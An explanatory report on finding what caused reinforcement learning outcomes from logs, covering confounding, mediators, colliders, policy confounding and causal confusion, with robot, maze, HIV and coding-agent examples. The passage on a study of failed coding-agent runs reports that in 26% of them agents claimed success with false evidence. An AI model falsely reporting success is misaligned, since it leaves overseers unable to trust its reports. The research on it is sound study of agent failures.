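# Finding what caused a reinforcement learning outcome from logged trajectories

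## What a log contains and what it means to explain an outcome

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Such agents play games, steer robots and, as language models with access to software tools, browse the web and write code. When an attempt at a task succeeds or fails, the people who run the agent usually want to know which steps caused the outcome. Often they have only a record of the attempt, because it involved a physical machine or a real customer and can't be repeated. Finding the cause in such a record is difficult because many things in it are correlated with success without causing it.

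A log records states, actions and rewards. The state is everything about the environment's current situation that affects what happens next, such as a robot's position or a shop's inventory. At each step the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. Some policies always pick the same action in the same state, while others assign each action a probability and sample from those probabilities. The policy that produced a log is the logging policy (many papers call it the behaviour policy). A trajectory, or episode, is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from the start of the task to its end.

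*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) mentions a small task in which an agent must collect a key before it can open a door later. The table shows an invented episode of a similar task. Two equally good passages lead to the door, and the lock jams one time in five even when the agent has the key.

| Step | State | Action | Reward |
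|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First room, beside the key | Pick up the key | 0 |
| 1 | First room, key in hand | Walk to the fork | 0 |
| 2 | Fork, key in hand | Take the left passage | 0 |
| 3 | At the door, key in hand | Turn the key; the door opens | 1 |

A log is incomplete. It has no row for the right passage, because the agent did not take it. If the agent arrives without the key, the log does not show whether the lock would have jammed. Many agents also perceive only part of the state, so the log records their observations but not the rest of the state.

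The return is the sum of the rewards from step *t* to the last step *T*:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step *k*, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, the return from step 0 is the total reward, which is 1 in the table. The outcome to be explained is either this total or just success or failure.

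The value of a state is the return to expect from there if the policy continues as usual:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all the ways the episode could continue, which depend on chance and the policy. Suppose the agent picks up the key in half of its episodes. It succeeds in 80% of the episodes where it has the key and in none of the others, so the value of the starting state is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4.

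The advantage of an action is the expected return after that action, $Q(s,a)$, minus the value of the state in which the agent took it:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Picking up the key has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and leaving it behind has an advantage of −0.4. At the fork, the value is 0.8 whichever way the agent turns, so taking the left passage has an advantage of zero. That turn was part of the successful trajectory but did not contribute to the success. Pignatelli and colleagues make the same point with a task in which the first move alone determines the result, so every later move is optimal even though none affects the outcome.

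### One result, many decisions

Marvin Minsky described the credit assignment problem in 1961. A game of chess ends in a win or a loss after a vast number of decisions, and a learning machine that wins must divide the credit among them. Credit here is a number that measures how much a step contributed to the outcome.

Minsky thought that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit works only where the decisions are largely independent of one another, and that machines built that way can solve only easy problems. One of his examples was a program by Friedberg that generated short computer programs at random and, whenever one of them worked, reinforced its individual instructions. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have needed. Minsky thought it did badly because instructions work in groups, so an instruction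 has no fixed worth of its own. In the table, for example, picking up the key is worth nothing to an agent that never walks to the door.

A reward that comes only at the end makes all this worse. Someone who read the reward column of the table literally would credit the last action with the whole outcome. Rewards along the way would narrow the search, but many tasks offer none, and their episodes are long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives a typical range of 10 to more than 100 turns for agents that use tools, and cites one software-repair setup that averages about 64. Even if each of 64 turns offered only two options, there would be 2⁶⁴ possible sequences, roughly 18 billion billion, and the final reward would only separate them into successes and failures. Some widely used training methods give every step of an episode the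 same credit. As Zhang points out, a wrong tool call at turn 3 then receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

Delay has two sources, and they call for different answers. Sometimes an action pays off only if the right further actions follow, as with the key. In other cases the early action has already determined the result, which merely takes a long time to appear, so everything the agent does in between is irrelevant. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, most methods of assigning credit rely on closeness in time, and in the second case they credit whatever the agent was doing shortly before the end.

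Researchers agree much more on the informal question than on how to express it mathematically. Pignatelli and colleagues compare ten measures of an action's influence, including the advantage, and conclude that the best measure for a given problem is still an open question. They also note that expected returns are comparatively easy to learn because they reflect a statistical association between actions and outcomes, whereas a causal measure is more reliable but much harder to obtain from data.

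### Why this action, and why this outcome

Much of the research on explaining such agents concerns their choices rather than the outcomes of episodes. Explaining a choice means identifying what in the state, or in the consequences the agent expected, led the policy to it, while explaining an outcome means identifying which steps or events made the episode end as it did. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain the policy as a whole, a particular sequence of interactions, or the choice of a single action. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) similarly distinguishes the features of a state that lead to an action from the time steps that contribute to the final reward.

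Why an agent took an action and whether that action affected the outcome can be entirely separate questions. The agent may have turned left at the fork because its policy favours the better-lit passage. This fully explains the turn, but the turn didn't affect the outcome because the agent would have reached the door either way. The agent may also have picked up the key because of a random draw. In that case, there is no further reason for the choice worth reporting, even though the success depended on it. From here on, this report considers only explanations of outcomes.

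### The vocabulary of cause

Causal claims need a model of what depends on what. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and an independent chance input. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a clinic with two treatments. Chance alone sets a patient's age, on a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients at or above 0.8 and treatment 1 to everyone younger. Under treatment 0, a patient recovers if her age is below 0.4. Under treatment 1, the limit is lower, say 0.2.

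The second of these equations describes how the physicians behave. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the usual reinforcement learning models leave the choice of action to the learner, while a structural causal model includes the process that chose the action. For a log, that process is the logging policy.

Age is a confounder in the clinic because it affects both which treatment patients receive and whether they recover, so the two would be correlated even if the treatment had no effect. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because all of those patients are old, while 25% of the patients on treatment 1 do. Treatment 1 therefore looks better, but if the physicians gave it to everyone, only 20% would recover, compared with 40% if they gave everyone treatment 0.

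Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside rather than observing it. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing its needle down by hand doesn't cause rain. In the model, an intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. This is written do(...). In the clinic example, P(recovery | treatment 0) is 0 because none of the patients who actually received treatment 0 recovered, while P(recovery | do(treatment 0)) is 0.4 because 40% of patients would recover if everyone received it.

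A mediator is something through which a cause has its effect. For example, an alarm clock helps its owner catch the early train by waking her, so being awake is the mediator. If she compares only mornings when she was awake at six, the alarm will seem to make no difference, because the comparison holds the mediator fixed. Similarly, having the key in hand is a mediator between picking it up and opening the door.

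A collider is a common effect of two causes, and looking only at cases that share the effect can create a link between those causes. For example, a car may fail to start because its battery is flat or because its tank is empty. These faults may be unrelated across all the cars in a car park, but among the cars that won't start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely.

### Three questions about one outcome

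With these terms in place, "what caused the success?" splits into three questions. Bareinboim and colleagues associate them with seeing, doing and imagining.

*What predicts the outcome?* This question concerns how much seeing one thing should change one's belief about another, written P(y | x). Suppose the environment displays a key symbol whenever the agent holds the key. The symbol then predicts an open door exactly as well as the key does, but drawing the symbol on the screen would not open the door. The log alone is enough to answer questions of this kind, but a reader may mistake a prediction for an effect.

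*What would change the outcome on average?* The quantity here is P(y | do(x)). Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a driver who asks whether braking hard will avoid an accident. In the key task, making the agent pick up the key raises its chance of success from 0 to 0.8. The 0.8 is an average over all possible episodes after the pickup, with and without a jammed lock.

*What would have changed the outcome in this episode?* The driver now looks back and asks whether hard braking prevented the accident. The answer is a counterfactual, which changes one thing in a single episode and keeps that episode's chance events. P(y_x | x′, y′) is the probability that the outcome would have been *y* under *x*, given that in fact *x′* happened and *y′* followed.

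An action that helps on average may make no difference in a particular episode. Suppose the agent picked up the key but the lock jammed. Picking up the key was the right choice, but the episode would have failed either way. Now suppose the agent left the key behind and failed. Whether picking it up would have saved the episode depends on whether the lock would have jammed, which is unknown because the agent never tried the lock. If jams occur independently of what the agent does, the best available answer is a 0.8 probability that picking up the key would have saved the episode, although in that specific episode it either would have or wouldn't have.

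Common statements of the credit assignment problem don't consistently distinguish average effects from what happened in a single episode. Among the versions that Pignatelli and colleagues collect, one is to measure an action's influence on future rewards, which is a matter of averages. Another is to determine how much earlier actions contributed to an outcome that has already occurred. Pignatelli and colleagues treat all the versions as consistent with Minsky's question. Informally that is right, but the two jammed-lock cases show that a correct answer to one of these problems can be a wrong answer to the other. Explaining why a particular episode ended as it did requires facts about that episode, which the data may not contain. Zhang proves that average effects can also be impossible to determine when a log omits part of the state, even to the point of not knowing whether an action helped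 or harmed.

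## How actions that respond to the situation create misleading correlations

Zhang's proof concerns logs that omit part of the state, but a complete log can mislead too. Agents choose their actions in response to the situation, so some actions occur mostly in episodes that were already going badly. A simple count then makes those actions look like causes of failure.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. A robot delivers parcels inside a large building, and its log holds 1,000 episodes. At the start of each episode it tosses a coin to decide whether to inspect the route. An inspection gives the staff time to remove obstacles, so the route is blocked with probability 0.2 if the robot inspected it and 0.6 if it did not. The robot then sets off and may call for help. It calls with probability 0.8 when the route is blocked and 0.2 when the route is clear. The probability that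 the delivery succeeds depends on the route and on the help:

| Route | Success without help | Success with help |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Clear | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Inspection affects the delivery only through its effect on whether the route is blocked or clear. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the counts in the log match these probabilities exactly.

### Why calling for help looks harmful

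The robot inspected the route in 500 episodes, and 100 of those routes were blocked. Of the 500 routes it did not inspect, 300 were blocked. Across all 1,000 episodes, the robot called for help on 320 of the 400 blocked routes and 120 of the 600 clear ones.

| Route | Call for help | Episodes | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Yes | 320 | 160 | 50% |
| Blocked | No | 80 | 24 | 30% |
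| Clear | Yes | 120 | 108 | 90% |
| Clear | No | 480 | 384 | 80% |

Calling for help raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points when the route is blocked and by 10 when it is clear. As 40% of the routes are blocked, the average effect is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14 points. Someone who ignores the route and adds the rows together will get the wrong sign. Episodes with a call succeed in 268 of 440 cases (60.9%) and episodes without one in 408 of 560 (72.9%), so calling for help appears to lower the chance of success by 12 points.

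The state of the route is a confounder, like age in the clinic example. The route was blocked in 73% of the episodes with a call and 14% of those without one, so the raw comparison is between mostly difficult deliveries and mostly easy ones.

It is possible to split the raw difference into an effect and a bias. Let $Y$ be 1 if the delivery succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ be what $Y$ would have been with and without help. Then

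$$
\begin{aligned}
P(Y{=}1 \mid \text{call}) - P(Y{=}1 \mid \text{no call}) ={}& \big[P(Y_1{=}1 \mid \text{call}) - P(Y_0{=}1 \mid \text{call})\big] \\
&+ \big[P(Y_0{=}1 \mid \text{call}) - P(Y_0{=}1 \mid \text{no call})\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line on the right is the effect of help in the episodes where the robot called. Without help, those 440 episodes would have produced 320 × 0.3 + 120 × 0.8 = 192 successes, or 43.6%, so help added 17.3 points. This is more than the average of 14 because the robot calls mostly where help is most useful. The bottom line is the bias, which is the gap that would have existed between the two groups if nobody had helped. It is 43.6% − 72.9%, or about −29 points, which outweighs the benefit of help.

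If the robot had tossed a coin to decide whether to call, the bias would be zero. The bias arises because the robot calls when it needs help, and the more reliably it does so, the worse its calls look in the logs.

### Why the effect of inspection disappears

Deliveries succeeded in 374 of the 500 episodes with an inspection (74.8%) and in 302 of the 500 without one (60.4%). Here the raw difference of 14.4 points is the true effect, because the robot tossed a coin to decide whether to inspect, so nothing about the situation influenced the decision.

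After seeing the error about help, an analyst may want to compare similar cases again by looking at blocked and clear routes separately.

| Route | Success with inspection | Success without inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 46 of 100 (46%) | 138 of 300 (46%) |
| Clear | 328 of 400 (82%) | 164 of 200 (82%) |

The effect has vanished, because the route is a mediator for inspection and this comparison holds it fixed.

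So the analyst must control for the state of the route when judging the effect of calling for help, but must not control for it when judging the effect of inspection, because the route becomes blocked or clear after the inspection and before the call. In a longer episode, almost every state likewise results from earlier actions and influences later ones.

A single regression can't estimate both effects correctly. A regression predicts the outcome from several variables at once and gives each variable a coefficient, which is the difference in the predicted outcome associated with that variable when the others stay the same. If the variables are inspection, route and help, the coefficient for help is right, but inspection appears to have no effect. Leaving out the route makes help look harmful again. Among episodes with an inspection, 70.0% of those with a call for help succeed, compared with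 77.1% of those without a call. Among episodes without an inspection, the figures are 55.7% and 66.4%.

### The same problem in medicine

Doctors also act in response to what they see, and epidemiologists have studied the resulting confounding for decades. They call it time-varying confounding affected by earlier treatment. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, call it intermediate confounding, while *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* uses the term "treatment-confounder feedback".

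The usual example is HIV. The virus destroys immune cells called CD4 cells, so a low CD4 count indicates advanced disease. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* (Rop, Maposa and colleagues, 2025) describes treatment before 2016, when doctors started antiretroviral drugs only after a patient's count had fallen below a threshold. The drugs then raised the count. The count at each visit therefore depended on earlier treatment, and it influenced both later treatment and the patient's health. In the robot example, the count corresponds to the state of the route, early treatment to the inspection, and later treatment to the call. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains more generally that, with this kind of feedback, one variable can be both a mediator of a later outcome and a confounder of a later treatment.

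Edmonds, Yotebieng and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Highly Active Antiretroviral Therapy*, followed 790 children with HIV in Kinshasa, 619 of whom started treatment at some point. The children who started treatment were sicker from the beginning. CD4 cells made up a median of 13% of their lymphocytes, a group of white blood cells that includes CD4 cells, compared with 22% in the children who never started. The researchers estimated the hazard ratio, the death rate with treatment divided by the death rate without it at the same point in the follow-up. A ratio below 1 means that treatment protects.

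| Method | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for health | 1.38 | 0.84–2.27 |
| Regression with health at the start | 0.73 | 0.41–1.31 |
| Regression with health at the start and later health, including CD4 | 0.67 | 0.37–1.21 |
| Weighting for treatment, dropout and missed visits | 0.25 | 0.06–0.95 |

Without adjustment, the drugs appear, if anything, to raise the death rate, for the same reason that calls for help appear to harm the robot. Adding the later CD4 measurements to an ordinary regression barely changes the estimate, because much of the drugs' benefit comes through CD4 cells. The last method weights each child's record by how likely the child was to receive the treatment actually given, which removes the confounding without holding later health fixed. Only 80 children died, so the interval is wide, and the method assumes that the records contain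 everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. Still, the estimate is almost the same as the 0.24 that an earlier study of US children obtained with a suitable method.

Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, had already warned that standard adjustment gives biased answers whenever earlier treatment affects a confounder. Igelström and colleagues give two reasons. Holding the confounder fixed blocks the part of the earlier treatment's effect that passes through it, as in the inspection example. It can also create a link between the earlier treatment and an unrecorded cause of the confounder. Suppose a treated child and an untreated child have the same low CD4 count. The treated child's count is low despite the drugs, which suggests a more aggressive infection. Comparing children with equal counts therefore tends to match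 sicker treated children with healthier untreated ones.

Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, constructed a data set in which the true effect of the treatments is known. It has 15,000 imaginary people, two successive treatments and a health measurement in between. The first treatment affects the measurement, and the rate at which people receive the second treatment depends on the measurement. If everyone received both treatments, 48% would have the bad outcome, compared with 66% if nobody received either. An analyst who ignores the measurement finds the bad outcome in 51% of people who received both treatments and 39% of people who received neither, so a benefit of 18 percentage points looks like a harm of 12. Adjusting for the measurement in the usual way gives 59% for both groups, which wrongly suggests that the treatments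 have no effect.

### Hidden causes of a later state

In the comparison of children with equal CD4 counts, the count is a collider. *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 survey, traces spurious correlations to two sources, unobserved common causes and colliders. It also points out that an agent that learns by trying out actions observes the effects of those actions directly, but this does not reveal how everything else in the situation influences the outcome. For example, the robot's coin toss protects the raw comparison for inspection from spurious correlations, but only until an analyst sorts the episodes by what happened afterwards.

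Suppose that, in the robot example, the corridors are crowded in half of the episodes and the log does not record this. When they are crowded, the route is blocked with probability 0.4 after an inspection and 0.8 without one. When they are empty, the probabilities are 0 and 0.4. These average to the same 0.2 and 0.6 as before. A crowd also lowers the chance of success by 12 percentage points, whether or not the route is blocked.

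The coin toss is still fair, so the corridors are crowded equally often with and without an inspection, and the true effect of inspection is still 14.4 points. Among the blocked routes, however, the corridors were crowded in all 100 episodes with an inspection, because an inspected route is blocked only when the corridors are crowded, and in only 200 of the 300 episodes without one. Inspection therefore appears to reduce success by 4 points in this group, a third of the 12 points lost to crowding. Among the clear routes, the corridors were crowded in 37.5% of the episodes with an inspection and 25% of those without one, so inspection appears to reduce success by 1.5 points. Holding the route's status fixed hides the benefit of inspection and makes it look harmful. More episodes would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

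A trial of diabetes treatment has the same structure. In *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, the later state is HbA1c, a blood test that reflects a patient's average blood sugar over recent months. Earlier treatment and an unmeasured risk factor both affect HbA1c. HbA1c also influences later treatment, so an analyst has a good reason to adjust for it, but adjusting with ordinary regression biases the estimated effect of the initial treatment.

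### Difficult tasks produce long episodes and failures

Sometimes the confounder is the task itself, since a hard task can make an episode both longer and more likely to fail. This is common in the logs of coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run tests to fix software. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compares three agents on two sets of tasks and finds that failed trajectories are between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successful ones. This correlation alone is not enough to conclude that an agent that has taken many steps has lost its way, or that stopping it early would save money.

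*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) tested this on 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents working on the same 500 tasks, which came from real bugs in open-source Python projects. For every agent, failed trajectories were longer than successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. But every agent also took more steps on harder tasks. The paper then compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that only some agents solved. The result reversed, with successful trajectories averaging 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6.

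This does not establish that extra steps help. Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge that comparing an agent's runs across tasks does not control for task difficulty, and that comparing different agents on one task does not control for the agent. A stronger model may both take more steps and solve more tasks. Running the same agent on the same task many times would remove both problems, but the data contain only one run of each agent on each task. Even with repeated runs, early luck could both shorten an episode and make it succeed.

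The same doubt applies to the habits that correlate with success in these data. Agents that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks (the correlation across the 19 agents was 0.68), and so did agents that spent a larger share of their steps on testing. However, each agent kept roughly the same habits across tasks. An agent using Claude 3 Opus, an older model, started editing immediately on every task and solved 15% of them. One using the newer Claude 4 Sonnet waited more than nine steps before editing and solved 70%. The newer model is better in many other ways, so waiting may have contributed a lot or nothing. Another agent hardly tested its work and still solved 78%. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could flag runs in which the agent edits too early. That would be reasonable as a prediction, but making an agent wait longer before editing would not necessarily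 improve its results.

### Symptoms of a failure that has already happened

Confounding by difficulty begins before the episode, but other misleading correlations arise near its end, when the outcome has in effect been decided and the agent changes its behavior in response. Anyone looking for what failed episodes have in common will easily find these symptoms of failure, because they are often the most conspicuous part of the log.

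Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed trajectories of command-line coding agents, collected from May 2025 onwards using seven language models. In each trajectory, annotators marked the error that decided the outcome (median step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (median about step 12) and the first visible sign of trouble (median about step 16). The median trajectory length was 27 steps.

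In one of their cases, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository and got an error because no repository was found. In the log, the failure seems to begin with this attempt to save, 21 steps after the mistake.

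Fabrication is easily mistaken for a cause of failure. In 26% of the failed trajectories, the agent claimed success with false evidence, but in 84% of these cases the fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery. Preventing it would rarely have saved the task, though it would still be worthwhile because it would make the agent's reports more truthful. Long series of repairs can mislead in the same way. In 24% of the failed trajectories, the agent spent most of its remaining steps, typically about 21, fixing the wrong problem.

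These findings depend on human judgement. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked each trajectory and chose the final labels. The two agreed closely, but they knew that the trajectories had failed and worked backwards from the failures. Zhao and colleagues note that "unrecoverable" means only that they observed no recovery, as they did not try a different action at the decisive step.

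A separate model read only the beginning of each trajectory and judged whether the run was already lost. Even when given the task's requirements, it caught at most 28.8% of the lost runs. The early errors may be that hard to see at the time, or some of them may look decisive only to someone who knows how the episode ended.

### What happens when only some episodes are studied

People who investigate failures often read only the failed trajectories. In the original robot example, 172 of the 324 failures (53%) contain a call for help. To tell whether calling is associated with failure, we also need to know how often the robot calls when it succeeds. Even then, the comparison is confounded, as described above.

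In Zhao and colleagues' study of coding agents, 71% of the successful trajectories contain at least one error, from which the agent recovered. Every failed trajectory they annotated contains a decisive error, so someone who read only the failures might wrongly think that errors separate failure from success.

The researchers conclude that success depends on whether the agent responds to signs of trouble. Such signs appeared in 74% of successful trajectories and 72% of failed ones, but the agent responded to at least one of them in 92% of those successful trajectories and only 37% of those failed ones. Part of this gap may arise because the researchers counted only responses made while recovery was still possible. That period covers the whole of a successful trajectory, but in a failed one it ends at the point of no recovery, which typically comes before the first visible sign. The agent therefore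 had less opportunity to respond in time in failed trajectories, however attentive it was.

Restricting the data to one outcome can also create correlations between otherwise unrelated variables, because the outcome is a collider. Igelström and colleagues mention the classic version, Berkson's bias, in which studies of hospital patients find false associations between risk factors because each factor makes admission more likely. In the example of the robot with crowded corridors, inspection and crowding were unrelated over all 1,000 episodes. Among the failures alone, the corridors were crowded in 71% of the episodes with an inspection and 64% of those without one, so someone with only the failures might conclude that inspections cause crowding.

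Selection can also happen gradually. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* (Iwagami, Ishimaru and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 42 leukaemia patients, half of whom received the drug mercaptopurine. By the tenth week, 13 of the 21 untreated patients had relapsed, compared with 5 of the 21 treated ones. A comparison that starts in week ten therefore includes only eight untreated patients, probably those with the best prospects, so the two groups are no longer equivalent even if they were at the start. Comparing what agents do at step 20 has the same problem, because every episode that ended earlier is missing.

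Some episodes never reach the analyst. Zhao and colleagues planned 5,040 runs, but 1,197 crashed or did not finish, mostly because of problems with the surrounding software. They then kept only 89 of the 240 tasks so that they could compare all the agents on the same ones. This makes the comparison fairer, but if agents go wrong later on the tasks that tend to crash, the median of seven steps to the decisive error is too low for the full set of tasks.

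## How a settled policy ties unrelated features together

Even a log that contains every episode can mislead if the agent did nearly the same thing in all of them. This often happens late in training, because the agent tries many actions at first, finds a policy that works and then repeats it. The later episodes follow a few fixed paths, so features that are unrelated in the environment occur together every time. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. These links exist only because of the policy and disappear when it changes, whereas a blocked route makes a delivery harder under any policy.

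### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example in *Bad Habits* is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which goal is correct. The correct goal gives a reward of +1, the wrong one gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent can always see its location, but it sees the signal only at the start and has to remember it.

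While the agent is still wandering, predicting its reward requires both the signal and the agent's location. Once it has learned the task, it may always move up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follow that path to the end. If it does, its location reveals the signal from the first step onwards, so location alone predicts the reward.

The signal determines which goal gives a reward. Under the settled policy, it also determines the agent's first move and, through that move, every later location, so it is a common cause of location and reward. If the agent moved at random, the signal would not influence where it went. Recording the signal in the log does not solve the problem, because no episode combines a green signal with the lower path.

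To define policy confounding, Suau and colleagues use a representation, written $\Phi(s)$, which keeps some features of the state and ignores the rest. A policy $\pi$ confounds the representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s_t), a_t) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s_t)), a_t)$$

or if the same mismatch appears in the probabilities of what happens next. The left side is the reward in the states that the policy actually visits, given the values of the features kept. The right side is the reward when someone sets those features from outside. The ignored features can then take any value, including values that never occur with these features under the policy.

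Suppose the representation keeps only the location. Under the settled policy, the agent reaches the green goal only after a green signal, so the left side is +1. If someone puts the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, the reward is +1 or −1 and averages 0 if the two signals are equally likely.

Policy confounding can also make an irrelevant feature look important. If nothing in a maze is random and the agent always takes the same route, you can tell where the agent is from the step number. The step number then predicts the reward just as accurately as the location does.

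### What the experiments found

Suau and colleagues trained agents in three grid worlds and tested them in versions that forced them off their usual paths. The new paths were also possible in the original worlds.

| Grid world | Task | What the agent can come to ignore | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | Reach the goal that matches the signal | The signal | Ice makes the agent slip between the upper and lower paths |
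| Key2Door | Collect a key, then open a door at the end of a corridor | Whether it has collected the key | The agent starts near the door, without the key |
| Diversion | Cross a grid with two rows | Which row it is in | An obstacle forces it into the bottom row |

The experiments compared two common training methods, PPO and DQN, with 10 random seeds each. PPO learns only from episodes the current policy has just produced. DQN learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that includes the actions of earlier policies. In all three worlds, PPO's performance in the test version rose at first, then fell once the agent had committed to one path. DQN performed optimally in both versions.

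DQN's advantage depended on the size of the buffer. The agent could still find the right goal in the icy maze when the buffer held 100,000 steps, but its performance there declined when the buffer held only 10,000, because recent, nearly identical episodes had replaced the varied early ones.

Replacing PPO's choice with a random action 20% of the time also helped. The agent no longer got worse in the icy maze. The random actions helped in Diversion too, but not in Key2Door, possibly because of the layout of its corridor. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) analysed a slightly different version of the task and found that even an agent that moves at random has the key 83% of the time when it is next to the door. For an agent that chooses the best action 90% of the time, the figure is 99.9%. Occasional random moves therefore do little to weaken the correlation between being next to the door and having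 the key.

Suau and colleagues checked directly whether the agents had stopped using the signal, since poor test results alone do not prove it. They gave the PPO network the same history twice, switched the signal the second time, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly influenced the probabilities near the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps, it affected only the first move.

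Suau and colleagues built these tiny worlds to expose the problem, and they leave open how common policy confounding is in realistic settings. But they cite earlier work that found similar symptoms, such as agents that succeeded at Atari games by memorising sequences of actions.

### The advantage function as a partial remedy

*Breaking Habits* argues that the advantage function, which many policy gradient methods already use, makes these habits less likely. These methods adjust the probability of each sampled action according to a score, which can be the expected return *Q* or the advantage, which is *Q* minus the value of the state. On average, both give the same update. But each update uses a limited batch of experience, and once the policy has settled, that batch comes almost entirely from the usual situation.

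The table gives Suau's figures for moving right from the cell next to the door, towards the door. The value he subtracts from *Q* depends only on the agent's location, as if the agent ignored the key.

| Probability of the best action | Probability of having the key | *Q* with key | *Q* without key | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 1 | 0 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
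| 0.9 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If the score is *Q*, every ordinary success pushes the agent towards moving right, while the rare attempt without the key has a score of zero and teaches it nothing. With the advantage, the ordinary success hardly counts and the rare mistake counts a great deal. Suau proves that

$$A_\Phi(s,a) = \big(1 - P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\big)$$

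Here $P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))$ is how often this exact state and action occur among all the state-action pairs that look alike under the representation, and $\tilde{Q}$ is the average *Q* of the others. In the first row, the agent has the key and moves right in 0.832 × 0.5 = 41.6% of cases, and the other cases have an average *Q* of 0.477. The advantage is therefore 0.584 × 0.523 = 0.305. The first factor, $1 - P$, shrinks as a case becomes more common.

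In the same three grid worlds, PPO agents trained on *Q* did badly off their usual paths, while those trained on the advantage did well. The 2023 experiments seem to contradict this, because PPO failed in them even though it normally uses advantages. Suau attributes this to most versions of PPO rescaling the advantages within each batch, which removes the effect. When he included this rescaling, the agents again failed in the modified Key2Door.

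In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent trained on the advantage also kept taking a variety of paths, while the one trained on *Q* settled on a single path for each signal. The advantage-trained agent's robustness may therefore come partly from more varied experience. Larger batches, which also add variety, helped agents trained on *Q* in two of the worlds but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze. Suau draws no conclusions about complex environments and stresses that using the advantage does not guarantee that an agent will learn the true causes.

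### When the agent itself relies on the wrong feature

An agent may not rely on a misleading link that appears in its log. Two agents could always take the same paths through the T-Maze even though one remembers the signal and the other goes only by its location. Their logs would be identical until something pushed them off course. An analyst who concluded from either log that location determines the reward would be wrong, but only the second agent has causal confusion, which means relying on a feature that merely accompanies the true cause.

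The term "causal confusion" comes from imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is already on, so it predicts the recorded braking well but drives badly.

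To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to what the agent could see in five control tasks and games. In Pong, this made the agent better at predicting the expert's actions in new recordings but worse at playing. To fix this, they trained one network that could act on any subset of the features, then tried different subsets in the environment. In two of the simpler tasks, tens of episodes were enough to identify the true causes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that these environments were simplified and the misleading feature had been explicitly added. It studies a widespread version of the problem that arises naturally, in which an agent that sees its recent history learns to repeat its last action.

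Physical robots can have the same problem. *CUPID* (2025) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background coincided with horizontal pulling. The robot therefore often pulled horizontally in front of a white background even when this made the upper book fall, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised the success rate to 84%.

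In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced causal confusion in a language model that could search the web and run Python code. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, and put a tag resembling a web index label in front of every factual question. Afterwards, the model searched the web on 40.1% of school maths problems with the tag and on 0.9% of the same problems without it. Its accuracy was almost the same (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without), so someone who looked only at success rates would probably have missed the extra searches.

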